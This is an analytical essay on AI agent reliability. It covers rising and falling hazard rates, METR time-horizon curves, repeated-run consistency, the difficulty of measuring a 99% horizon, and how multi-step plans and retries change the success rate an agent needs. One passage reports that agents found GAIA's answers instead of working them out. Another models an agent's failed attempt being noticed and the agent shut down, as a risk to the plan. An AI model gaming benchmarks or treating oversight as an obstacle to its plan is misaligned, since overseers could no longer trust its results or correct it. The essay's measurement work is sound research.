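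The effect of self-conditioning on the hazard rate depends on whether a mistake is fatal. In the adding task, one wrong total spoils the run, so later mistakes cannot lower the success rate further. The hazard there rises only if accuracy declines even with no earlier errors in the history, and that decline had almost disappeared in the largest models. Self-conditioning has more effect in ordinary work, where people and agents can recover from most slips, because a small error can make a fatal one more likely.

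Letting the models reason before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate whether every previous answer was right or every one was wrong. Since leading agents now reason before they act, self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a minor cause of their failures. But when Sinha and colleagues looked for it in more realistic settings, by reading annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, they judged that 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled it. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct is subjective.

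*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a rising hazard in reasoning models. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models on repetitive exercises of adjustable length, such as moving each letter in a string one place along the alphabet or adding two long numbers. An answer counted only if all of it was correct, so the success rate at each length gives a true survival curve. A constant hazard, which implies exponential decay, did not fit the data for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short problems, then collapsed far more abruptly than exponential decay allows, around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps across the combinations. Of the four steeper curves tested, a Weibull curve fit best for 14 of the 19 combinations, but the data could not clearly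 distinguish the four.

These models had no tools. An agent with a command line would shift the letters with a few lines of code and so should not lose its place. It is also unclear whether the models get worse as they proceed. In the formula that Hou and colleagues use, the error rate per step depends on the total length of the problem, so a long problem could be harder from its first letter onward.

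Records of agents at work also suggest that errors lead to more errors. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an agent usually carries on after its first mistake without noticing it, and fails to recover. Across 1,122 runs, reasoning and planning errors made up 46 percent of first mistakes but only 35 percent of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24 percent of first mistakes and 45 percent of all mistakes. This suggests that bad plans lead to bad actions. Task difficulty could explain some of the association, since hard tasks produce both early and late errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about such observational studies.

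That study also describes a model that separates making an error from failing because of it. An agent either has no uncorrected errors, has one, or has failed for good. With the study's illustrative numbers, an agent with no uncorrected errors has a 3 percent chance of making one at each step, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance per step of failing for good. The hazard starts at zero, because a new run contains no errors, and rises as errors accumulate. If the agent never corrects errors, the hazard climbs toward 3 percent per step. If it has a 50 percent chance of correcting an existing error at each step, the hazard levels off at about 0.3 percent. Under these assumptions, correcting errors cuts the eventual hazard about tenfold without changing how often the agent makes them.

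*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports a rising hazard, from 10,664 runs of mostly older models, but its measurement does not show one. Average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 44 percent in the last third. Because that average includes steps taken after the first error, it would fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant, provided that agents seldom recover. A constant hazard fits the paper's curves of success against length better in 28 of 36 cases. The paper also miscalculates a projection, giving 42 percent success over eight steps at a reliability of 0.61 per step, when the correct figure is 2 percent.

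### Repeated runs of the same task

Hazard seems to rise in the artificial exercises but fall in METR's suite. Zhao argues that METR's success curves cannot show a declining hazard. If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, including values well above 1.

However, METR runs each agent on each task several times, and Zhao uses the repeats to study how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent attempts the same one-hour task twice. If the hazard is constant, succeeding both times is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard declines, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first, so succeeding at both one-hour attempts is less likely than succeeding at one two-hour task, and the equivalent single task is longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter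 than two hours. In Zhao's model, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the original. This multiplier stays the same when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

For GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, the multiplier is about 1.4, which corresponds to a k slightly above 2. On the original suite, the 95 percent intervals for all five leading models lie entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compares only runs that METR launched at different times. No main analysis gives any model an interval entirely on the declining side.

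On the enlarged suite, the finding depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao uses every task with repeated runs, nine of the ten leading models have intervals for k that lie above 1. When he keeps only tasks whose length comes from timing people, none of the ten does. He has no confirmed explanation for the difference. A k above 1 could mean that an agent deteriorates as it works, or that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent from the outset. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run agents on the same task cut to several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

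So Ord's 2026 conclusion looks too strong as a claim about what happens during an attempt. It still holds as a description of how success declines across METR's tasks, which is what one needs to estimate a time horizon.

### How far apart the curves are at 99 percent

METR's data support a ratio of about 5 between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons, such as 10 hours and 2 hours. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 0.86, and a Weibull curve through them has a k of 0.70. A constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so if it matches the 50% horizon, it misses the 80% one.

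| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128 h | 55 h | 33 h |
| 50% | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| 80% | 2 h | 2 h | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 47 min | 41 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 2.9 min | 1.5 min | 8.7 min |
| 99.9% | 12 s | 3 s | 52 s |

METR's logistic curve also implies a declining hazard when its slope is 1 or less, so the logistic and Weibull columns are broadly similar. But the Weibull curve puts more of the hazard at the very beginning of the task, so cutting the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent means shortening the task 26-fold, compared with about 15-fold on the logistic curve and tenfold under constant hazard. On very long tasks the logistic hazard falls faster, which is why its 10 percent horizon is more than twice the Weibull one.

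The logistic and Weibull curves are almost impossible to tell apart over most of the range where METR has tasks, because their predicted success rates differ by at most about 3 percentage points for tasks between 10 minutes and 20 hours. At 100 hours the logistic curve predicts 12 percent success and the Weibull curve 3 percent, but METR's suite has no tasks that long. On three-minute tasks the predicted failure rates are 1.0 and 1.6 percent, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide.

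The data do not strongly favor either the Weibull or the standard logistic curve. When METR tested both on held-out task families, they predicted about equally well. Ord reports that the logistic fits slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, but he still leans slightly toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He calls horizons at 99 percent "deeply uncertain".

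Ord also says that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, whereas in the table it is half. The table gives both curves the same 80% horizon. When each curve is fitted separately, their 80% horizons can already differ, and the gap grows rapidly at higher success rates. For example, the best logistic fit might have a slope of 1, which is typical of Zhao's estimates for leading models on the original suite, and the best Weibull fit might have a k of 0.6. The 80% horizons would then differ by less than a factor of 2 (h50/4 and h50/6.6), but the 99% horizons would differ by a factor of about 12 (h50/99 and h50/1,160). Lowering k from 0.6 to 0.56 raises that factor to 19.

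Real success rates may not follow any of these smooth curves on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and the example agent would have to improve from about 93 to 99 percent as tasks get shorter over almost exactly that range. If its success rate hardly rises there, its 99% horizon could be shorter than all three estimates in the table. The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found that success falls steeply with length in software engineering and hardly at all in document processing, so a 99% horizon extrapolated from METR's mostly software tasks would not carry over to other jobs even if the curve were right.

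Small errors in the 80% horizon also have a large effect on the estimated 99% horizon. Suppose the example agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, but its 80% horizon could be between an hour and a half and a little over three hours. METR found about the same twofold range for Claude Opus 4.6 when it tried different reasonable curves. On a Weibull curve, this range gives a k between 0.6 and 1, and a 99% horizon between 31 seconds and 8.7 minutes.

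## Tasks an agent never solves and tasks it solves sometimes

These curves average over many tasks of the same length, and an agent can average 50 percent in two different ways. It might solve each task on half of its attempts, or it might solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never, in which case the outcome depends only on which task it gets.

Real agents fall between solving a fixed set of tasks every time and having an even chance on every task, and they are closer to the first. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on about 3 percent of these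 tasks, rather than two thirds.

Other AI systems show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often a system's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success depended only on task length and the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60 percent of cases, mostly on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the system. In METR's data, it happens in 83 percent. Six runs at one task therefore give much less information about an agent than one run at each of six tasks.

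### What retries can do

When an agent makes several attempts at a task, one can ask how often at least one attempt succeeds or how often they all do. If p is the agent's chance of success at a particular task, and its n attempts are independent, then

chance of success in at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − p)^n,

chance of success in all n attempts = p^n.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, averaged over all the tasks, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. Pass^k measures reliability, because someone who depends on an agent needs it to keep succeeding at tasks it has solved before. Pass@k shows what the agent can do when failed attempts do little harm.

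The table compares three agents with an average success rate of 50 percent. The middle row uses GPT-5's split and an assumed 50 percent success rate on the tasks with mixed results.

| How the 50 percent comes about | At least one of five attempts | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 97% | 3% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 66% | 34% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% |

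If an agent had an even chance of solving each task, a few retries would make success nearly certain. Under GPT-5's split, retries help only with the middle third of tasks, so five attempts raise the success rate to 66 percent and no number of attempts can raise it above 67. But the split also makes GPT-5 far more dependable than an agent with even chances, since it would succeed five times out of five on about a third of the tasks.

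Requiring several successes in a row therefore shortens the time horizon less than it would if tasks of the same length were all equally hard for an agent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in four out of four runs. On average, it was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With equally hard tasks, it would be about seven times shorter, assuming a slope of 0.84, fitted to all models together.

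The limit of 67 percent is uncertain because six failures in a row do not prove that a task is impossible. An agent with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row more than half the time. Six runs per task also cannot distinguish a 5 percent chance from zero. If GPT-5 had a 5 percent chance on each attempt at the third of tasks it never solved, five attempts would give 73 percent instead of 66, and fifty would give 97 percent. METR's split is therefore a good guide to the results of a handful of retries, but not of hundreds.

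Retries also help only if success can be detected and a failed attempt doesn't rule out another. They don't help with work that METR describes as both reliability-critical and hard to verify. Whether an agent can retry a step in a larger plan depends on the plan.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Because tasks differ, a success curve also cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance for a hard one. The hazard is then constant within every task. The agent's average success rate is 50 percent on one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks it succeeds on 81 percent of the easy ones and 1 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 41 percent. On three-hour tasks the average is 36.5 percent.

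The agent's average risk of failure falls from 50 percent in the first hour to 18 percent in the second and 11 percent in the third, even though no individual task gets safer as it goes on. The average falls because the agent fails the hard tasks almost at once, leaving mostly easy tasks, which have a low, steady risk.

Other stories fit the same averages. All tasks might be equally hard, with a risk that really does fall from 50 percent in the first hour to 18 percent in the second. Or half the tasks might be impossible, while the agent never fails in the first hour of the other half and fails 18 percent of the time in the second hour, which is a rising hazard. A second attempt at the same one-hour tasks tells them apart:

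| Within each task, the hazard | Success at one hour | Success at two hours | Two attempts at one hour both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| Stays constant | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| Rises | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Zhao's test relies on the last two columns matching when the hazard is constant. He also proves that a mix of tasks can look like a falling hazard much more generally. Any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show whether it did. When Zhao simulated such a mix and fitted a Weibull curve to single runs, he got a k of 0.53. That indicates a steeper decline in hazard than Hamilton found for leading models, even though every task's hazard in the simulation was constant.

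GPT-5's split is enough for a rough version of the test. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would succeed in both of two attempts about 42 percent of the time (a third, plus a quarter of a third). With a constant hazard, it should also complete 42 percent of tasks twice as long, but METR's curve gives only about 36 percent. The curve reaches 42 percent at about one and a half times the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length therefore lowers GPT-5's success rate more than requiring it to do the task twice, as would happen if the hazard rose.

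Zhao ran the full test on METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs on the original suite and 24,008 on the enlarged one. He kept models with repeated runs on at least 60 tasks, which left 33 models on the original suite and 20 on the enlarged one. He computed confidence intervals by resampling the families of similar tasks 1,000 times. For the five leading models on the original suite, succeeding in both of two attempts at a task was as likely as succeeding in a single attempt at a task about 1.2 to 1.35 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the multiplier would be 2. For the ten leading models on the enlarged suite, it was between 1.3 and 1.7. Newer models resemble GPT-5 in this. Zhao's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that it would succeed in both of two attempts at a task at its 50% horizon about 44 percent of the time.

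The test assumes that runs at the same task agree only because of how hard the task is for the agent. If METR launched several runs together and a server fault spoiled all of them, they would agree for another reason, and the hazard would wrongly seem to rise. Zhao found no clear sign that runs launched together agree more than runs launched at different times, but his check was weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13 percent of the time. A small correlation would not matter much, though. Correlation alone would have to reach at least 0.26 on the enlarged suite, and 0.57 on the original one, before a leading model's hazard looked constant.

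A greater worry is that the mix of tasks changes with length, since most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times. On the enlarged suite, the median multiplier is about 1.6 for all tasks together, 1.7 for tasks that METR timed people doing, and nearly 2 for tasks whose length a researcher estimated. The combined figure is lower than either of the others, although the three medians cover somewhat different sets of models. Some of the apparent rise in hazard may therefore come from pooling the two kinds of task. Zhao lists this as one possible explanation, along with errors in the times themselves, though random errors would usually make a rising hazard harder to detect.

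### Whether consistency has kept up with accuracy

If agents mostly solve a fixed set of tasks, they could become more accurate by extending that set, by succeeding more often on tasks with mixed results, or both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents' behavior across repeated attempts has changed as accuracy has risen. It defines twelve measures in four groups: consistency between attempts, robustness to changes in the wording or the environment, agents' ability to predict their own failures, and safety, meaning how often and how badly an agent breaks rules.

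Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is now the share of attempts that succeeded, and then averages the scores over tasks. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Three further measures of consistency compare the kinds of action an agent takes on each attempt, the order in which it takes them, and the resources it uses, such as time and money.

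Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline customer. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They turned off random sampling of words for models that allowed it, so their results may overstate how consistent agents are in normal use.

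Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability scores) rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways of approaching a task, so their results vary more. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order.

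The finding held after a substantial correction. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the newsletter post announcing the first version, reported that reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months. But the original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The final version fixed the formula, added newer models, and closed several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers instead of working them out. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

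Outcome consistency is a questionable guide to whether an agent succeeds every time, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17 percent of the time and has a consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. An agent that improves from very low accuracy will usually become less consistent at first, because it sometimes solves tasks it used to always fail. So part of the slow improvement in consistency comes from how consistency is defined.

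It is possible to recover a more useful number. With five attempts per task, an agent with accuracy a and outcome consistency C will succeed in both of two attempts at the same task with a probability of

a − (5/16)(1 − C).

The table applies this to four agents on Princeton's tracker.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Both of two attempts succeed | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
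| 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% | 23% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 36% | 64% |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 44% | 61% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 75% | 85% |

After succeeding at a task once, the least accurate agent has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at it again, and the most accurate has about a 94 percent chance. By this measure, dependability has improved considerably along with accuracy, but a 6 percent chance of failing at a task the agent has just completed is still high for unsupervised work.

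Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is close to perfect. Below that level, they say, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. For example, of the two agents with accuracies near 50 percent, the more consistent one has an 84 percent chance of repeating a success, compared with 72 percent for the other. But the less consistent agent is more likely to succeed at least once in two tries, even though it is slightly less accurate.

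## Why the 99 percent horizon has not been measured

A 99% time horizon is the length of task an agent completes 99 times out of 100. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would like to know it, but METR doesn't publish one. On its page of current measurements, METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, that the tasks would have to be very short, and that broken ones could easily distort the result. In METR's January post, Thomas Kwa writes that horizons at 99% and above "cannot be fit at all" without much larger and better benchmarks. The 99% horizons that people cite are therefore extrapolated from curves fitted mostly to lower success rates.

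### How many tasks it takes

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. He doesn't explain the number, but a standard calculation gives the same one. If an agent fails a fraction q of tasks of some length, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is

(1 − q)^n.

To rule out a failure rate of q with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

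q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln 0.05/n ≈ 3/n.

Even 300 successes in a row would show only that the agent probably fails no more than about 1 percent of tasks.

An agent tested on 300 tasks at its 99 percent horizon would fail about three. An agent that fails 2 percent of such tasks would still fail three or fewer about one time in seven, so the test separates the two agents poorly. If all 300 tasks are at the 99 percent horizon and the slope is known to be 0.84, the standard error of ln h99 is 1/(0.84·√(300·0.99·0.01)), or about 0.69. The 95 percent interval for the horizon then runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about four times it. Narrowing that to a factor of two either way would take about 1,150 tasks.

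The extrapolations put the 99% horizon of an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon between one and nine minutes. Measuring it would take about 900 tasks, divided into three bands that each cover a fourfold range of lengths and together run from 15 seconds to 16 minutes. METR's enlarged suite has only 228 tasks, with lengths from one second to 30 hours.

Running the same tasks many times is a poor substitute for running more separate tasks. Near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the results of two runs of the same task have a correlation of about two thirds. If the correlation were the same on short tasks, running each of 50 tasks six times would give only about as much information as running 70 separate tasks once each (300/(1 + 5 × 2/3)). Seventy successes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 4 percent. Nguyen and Fithian give repeated runs less weight in one of their models because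 of this correlation.

### Broken tasks

More tasks would not help if too many of them were broken. If a fraction b of tasks is impossible or wrongly scored as failed, an agent with a true success rate of p gets a measured rate of (1 − b)p. When b is 2 percent, a flawless agent scores 98 percent. Kwa points out that every model's 99 percent horizon then comes out as zero.

Smaller fractions of broken tasks also distort the measurement. If one task in 200 is broken, an agent's measured success rate reaches 99 percent only where its true rate is 99.5 percent, which makes its 99 percent horizon look less than half as long as it is. If one in 1,000 is broken, the measured horizon is about 12 percent too short. Mistakes in the agent's favor matter much less. If the scoring wrongly passes a tenth of all failures, a failure rate of 1 percent looks like 0.9 percent.

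METR's usual fit would not reveal that some short tasks are broken. It uses a logistic curve, which always rises toward 100 percent success as tasks get shorter. Broken short tasks make the curve flatter, but it still gives a 99 percent horizon above zero.

Existing benchmarks probably contain too many errors to measure a 99 percent horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update to METR's suite, notes that METR removed some flawed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left out nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks because of known errors. David Rein, interviewed on AXRP, describes a "noise ceiling" on some benchmarks, where errors stop models from reaching 100 percent.

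Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that label noise and ambiguous instructions in METR's tasks make measurements at 95 percent or above meaningless, though he thinks 80 percent is probably fine. LDJ, a pseudonymous forum user who had plotted trend lines at 80, 95 and 99 percent, replied that the method behind those lines largely avoided the problem. LDJ had read the horizons for six models off smoothed curves, rather than raw scores, and averaged how far each fell short of the same model's 50 percent horizon.

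Greenblatt's objection still seems right. Smoothing evens out random errors, but broken short tasks pull every model's curve in the same direction, so averaging over six models that attempted the same tasks doesn't remove that error.

### Very short tasks and missing kinds of task

METR says very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. Kwa concedes that the suite's shortest tasks are of lower quality than some easy public benchmarks. He argues that this hardly affects the long-run trend, because it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But the quality of the short tasks would matter a great deal for a 99% horizon.

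Length is also a weak guide to difficulty in this range. Difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and Moss suspects that length is almost useless for predicting the difficulty of very short tasks. Even a perfect set of tasks might therefore show success rates of 98 or 99 percent over a wide range of lengths, which would make the 99 percent horizon hard to locate.

Paying people to do the tasks would be relatively cheap. Four timings of each of 900 tasks, at an average of three to four minutes, come to about 200 hours, less than a tenth of the hours METR collected for its first suite. It would be harder to invent 900 small tasks that really differ from one another and to check every one. METR's recent work has instead focused on far longer tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues added in November and which are needed to measure the newest models' 50% horizons.

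The tasks must vary because a narrow set could miss whatever makes an agent fail in real use. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. If an agent always fails one type of job, and that type makes up 1 percent of real work, 79 families drawn at random from that work would miss it 45 percent of the time (0.99^79). The agent could then score nearly perfectly on the test and still fail 1 percent of its real work.

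METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. If one short task in fifty is visual, and an agent fails half of those, this weakness alone produces a 1 percent failure rate across all short tasks.

### Reliability ceilings in agents and people

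An agent may also have a reliability ceiling, a success rate below 100 percent that it never exceeds however short the task. In METR's March post, one of the alternative curves multiplies the logistic curve by a ceiling c:

p = c·σ(β(ln h − ln t)), and therefore hp = h·(c/p − 1)^(1/β).

Here h is almost the same as the 50% horizon. As p approaches c, the bracket and the horizon both shrink to zero. An agent with a ceiling of 98.5% has no 99% horizon. A ceiling lowers measured success in the same way as broken tasks do, so we cannot tell from success rates alone which is responsible.

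METR set the ceiling at 99.5 percent. It took the idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time, and says it did not consider the exact value carefully. The curve with the ceiling predicted results on held-out tasks about as well as the ordinary logistic curve, so METR's data don't show whether agents have a ceiling at that level.

Given the human figures, 99 percent is a strange standard to apply only to agents. A person who fails one trivial task in 100 would also have a very short 99 percent horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, objects that METR usually reports horizons at fixed success rates, even though it also measured how reliably people completed the tasks and could have compared agents with them.

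METR's contractors are a poor standard for reliability, however, because they had reasons to hurry or give up. Greenblatt suggests using experts who are told to keep testing until they are very confident that the task is done, and giving agents similar instructions. He would revise the tasks and the procedure until the experts succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Since neither people nor AI systems normally aim for such high reliability, he expects a 95 percent horizon measured without these steps to understate AI progress. LDJ agrees and adds that the 99 percent line was never meant to mark human-level performance.

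### Whether the 99 percent trend runs parallel

The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, as Kwa and colleagues first found, and METR argues from this that the 99 percent horizon has probably done the same. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, on which h50/h80 is 4^(1/β) and h50/h99 is 99^(1/β), so both ratios stay constant if the slope β does. The similar trends therefore show that the fitted slope has changed little, but not whether real success rates follow the curve up to 99 percent.

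If they do follow it, METR's argument holds up well. If the slope had risen from 0.75 to 0.85 over several years, the 80 percent horizon would have grown 24 percent more than the 50 percent horizon, which would be hard to notice. The 99 percent horizon would have grown about twice as much as the 50 percent horizon. That extra doubling is small compared with the roughly 200-fold growth in the 50 percent horizon between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

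The argument would fail if agents had a reliability ceiling, meaning a maximum success rate even on very short tasks. Suppose an agent has horizons of about 10 hours at 50 percent and 2 hours at 80 percent, and its ceiling rises from 98.5 to 99.5 percent. Its 80 percent horizon would grow by only about 6 percent, while its 99 percent horizon would go from nonexistent to a little over a minute. The 99 percent trend could therefore stay at zero for years and then jump, with almost no sign of either in the published horizons.

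There is some evidence that high-reliability horizons have grown along with the 50% horizon. Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve a lot, so if agents had improved at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, their slopes should have become flatter over the years. Instead, a single slope for all models gives the best predictions on held-out tasks. This evidence is weakest for the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose own slope was unusually flat. A parallel trend is still the best guess for how fast the 99% horizon grows, but it is little help in estimating how long that horizon is now.

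### Do higher thresholds explain what remains unautomated?

Soon after METR's first paper, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked why so many short tasks had not been automated if the best AI system could do hour-long ones. People were still writing their own emails, for example, though most emails take less than an hour to write. One of Epoch AI's three explanations was that real work often requires success rates of 95 percent or more.

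Epoch AI started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of about an hour at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio of 4 between them implies a slope of 1, which makes the 99 percent horizon 1/99 of the 50 percent horizon, or about 36 seconds. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation and notes that the data at such high success rates are poor. It also says it doesn't know what success rate is appropriate in general, and that people fail too.

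The paper concludes that reliability requirements can shorten a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. This doesn't depend on the 99 percent figure, because on the same curve the horizon falls tenfold at a 91 percent success rate and to about three minutes at 95 percent.

Reliability explains less about the emails themselves. Epoch AI's author went through some he had received and found that the obstacles were mostly missing information. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI system would need information on whether he wanted the job and when he was free. Even a system with a perfect score on METR's tasks would lack that information. Epoch AI accounts for this with its other two explanations, that horizons vary between kinds of work and that real tasks depend on one another and on their context, but it does not try to measure how much each of the three contributes.

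### What an adequate test would contain

An adequate test would sample tasks from the small jobs people give to agents. It would need at least 300 unrelated tasks in each range of task lengths, with enough ranges to include both the 80% and 99% horizons. Several careful experts would attempt every task first, so that the designers could repair or remove faulty tasks before any agent tried them. Removing tasks only after seeing which ones agents fail would inflate the success rate. Zhao warns that selecting tasks by whether other models solve them can also bias estimates of how the hazard changes.

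Reviewers could read every failure, since an agent at 99 percent produces only about three per band. They would have to check a random sample of the successes just as closely, or nearly all their corrections would raise the agent's score. Several runs per task would show whether the failures are occasional slips or come from a few tasks that the agent never solves. With that much data, researchers could replace the logistic curve with a more flexible one, as Kwa recommends for large benchmarks, and estimate the reliability ceiling instead of assuming it.

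*George Adams's Shortform* proposes testing for 99.9 percent success with many very short tasks. It compares research and engineering to self-driving, where each component more or less works but the combination is not dependable enough. By the same calculation as before, a 99.9 percent test needs about 3,000 tasks per band, and far fewer than one in 1,000 can be broken. The human experts would have to be at least five times as reliable as people who fail one trivial task in 200.

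## How the structure of a plan sets the success rate it needs

Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon, but many plans don't require agents to be that reliable. A plan here means a set of tasks that must all succeed to produce some outcome. The success rate an agent needs on each attempt depends on the number of tasks, whether the agent can try again, and the consequences of failure. If the plan is a single task with one attempt, the agent's chance of completing the plan is its chance of completing the task. The 50 percent horizon is then the right figure for judging when the plan has even odds of success.

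### Steps in a row

Suppose a plan has n steps, the agent gets one attempt at each, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

P = p^n.

An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each of ten independent steps has about a 0.1 percent chance of completing all ten. To have even odds of completing them, it needs a success rate of 93.3 percent on each step (0.5^(1/10)), and for a hundred steps it needs 99.3 percent. For even odds over n steps, the failure rate per step can be at most about (ln 2)/n, so a plan with ten times as many steps requires a failure rate about a tenth as high.

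The example agent from earlier has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. On a logistic curve, it reaches 93.3% on tasks of about 28 minutes and 99.3% on tasks of just under 2 minutes. Judging a hundred-step plan by the agent's 50% horizon would therefore overestimate how long each step can be by a factor of more than 300.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, its score on a benchmark of short tasks barely changes, but the number of steps it has a 50 percent chance of completing rises from 69 to 693. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore create an illusion of slowing progress.

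The steps may not be independent, though. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives limits that hold however the failures are related. The plan's chance of success is at most that of its least reliable step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. If a plan has ten steps that each succeed 93.3 percent of the time, its chance of success is between 33 and 93 percent.

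Correlation between steps raises a plan's chance of success, because the failures are concentrated in fewer plans. GPT-5, for example, succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If a plan consists of doing the same job ten times, an agent like this would finish it about a third of the time, compared with one time in a thousand if the steps were independent. A plan made up of ten different jobs would be closer to the independent case.

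### Failures the agent can survive

Now suppose the agent can try a task again unless a failure ends the plan, which happens with probability q after each failed attempt. Someone might notice the attempt and shut the agent down, for example, or the attempt might destroy something the plan needs. The agent succeeds immediately with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) it fails but survives, and is back where it started with the same overall chance P:

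P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P, and therefore P = p/(p + (1 − p)q).

If every failure ends the plan (q = 1), an agent with a 50 percent success rate per attempt has a 50 percent chance overall. If only one failure in ten ends the plan (q = 0.1), its chance rises to 91 percent. At that same q, even an agent that succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts has a 53 percent chance overall, and it makes only about five attempts on average before it succeeds or a failure ends the plan.

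Written in odds, the relationship is simpler:

P/(1 − P) = (1/q) · p/(1 − p).

Making each failure a tenth as likely to end the plan improves the plan's odds of success exactly as much as multiplying the agent's odds of success on each attempt by ten. The chance that a failure ends the plan therefore matters as much as how often the agent fails, but a time horizon measures only how often it fails.

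A plan can have several steps and allow retries at each one. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and each failure has a 10 percent chance of being fatal (q = 0.1), a ten-step plan succeeds 39 percent of the time (0.909^10), compared with 0.1 percent when every failure is fatal. The table shows the success rate an agent needs on each attempt to have a 50 percent chance of completing the whole plan.

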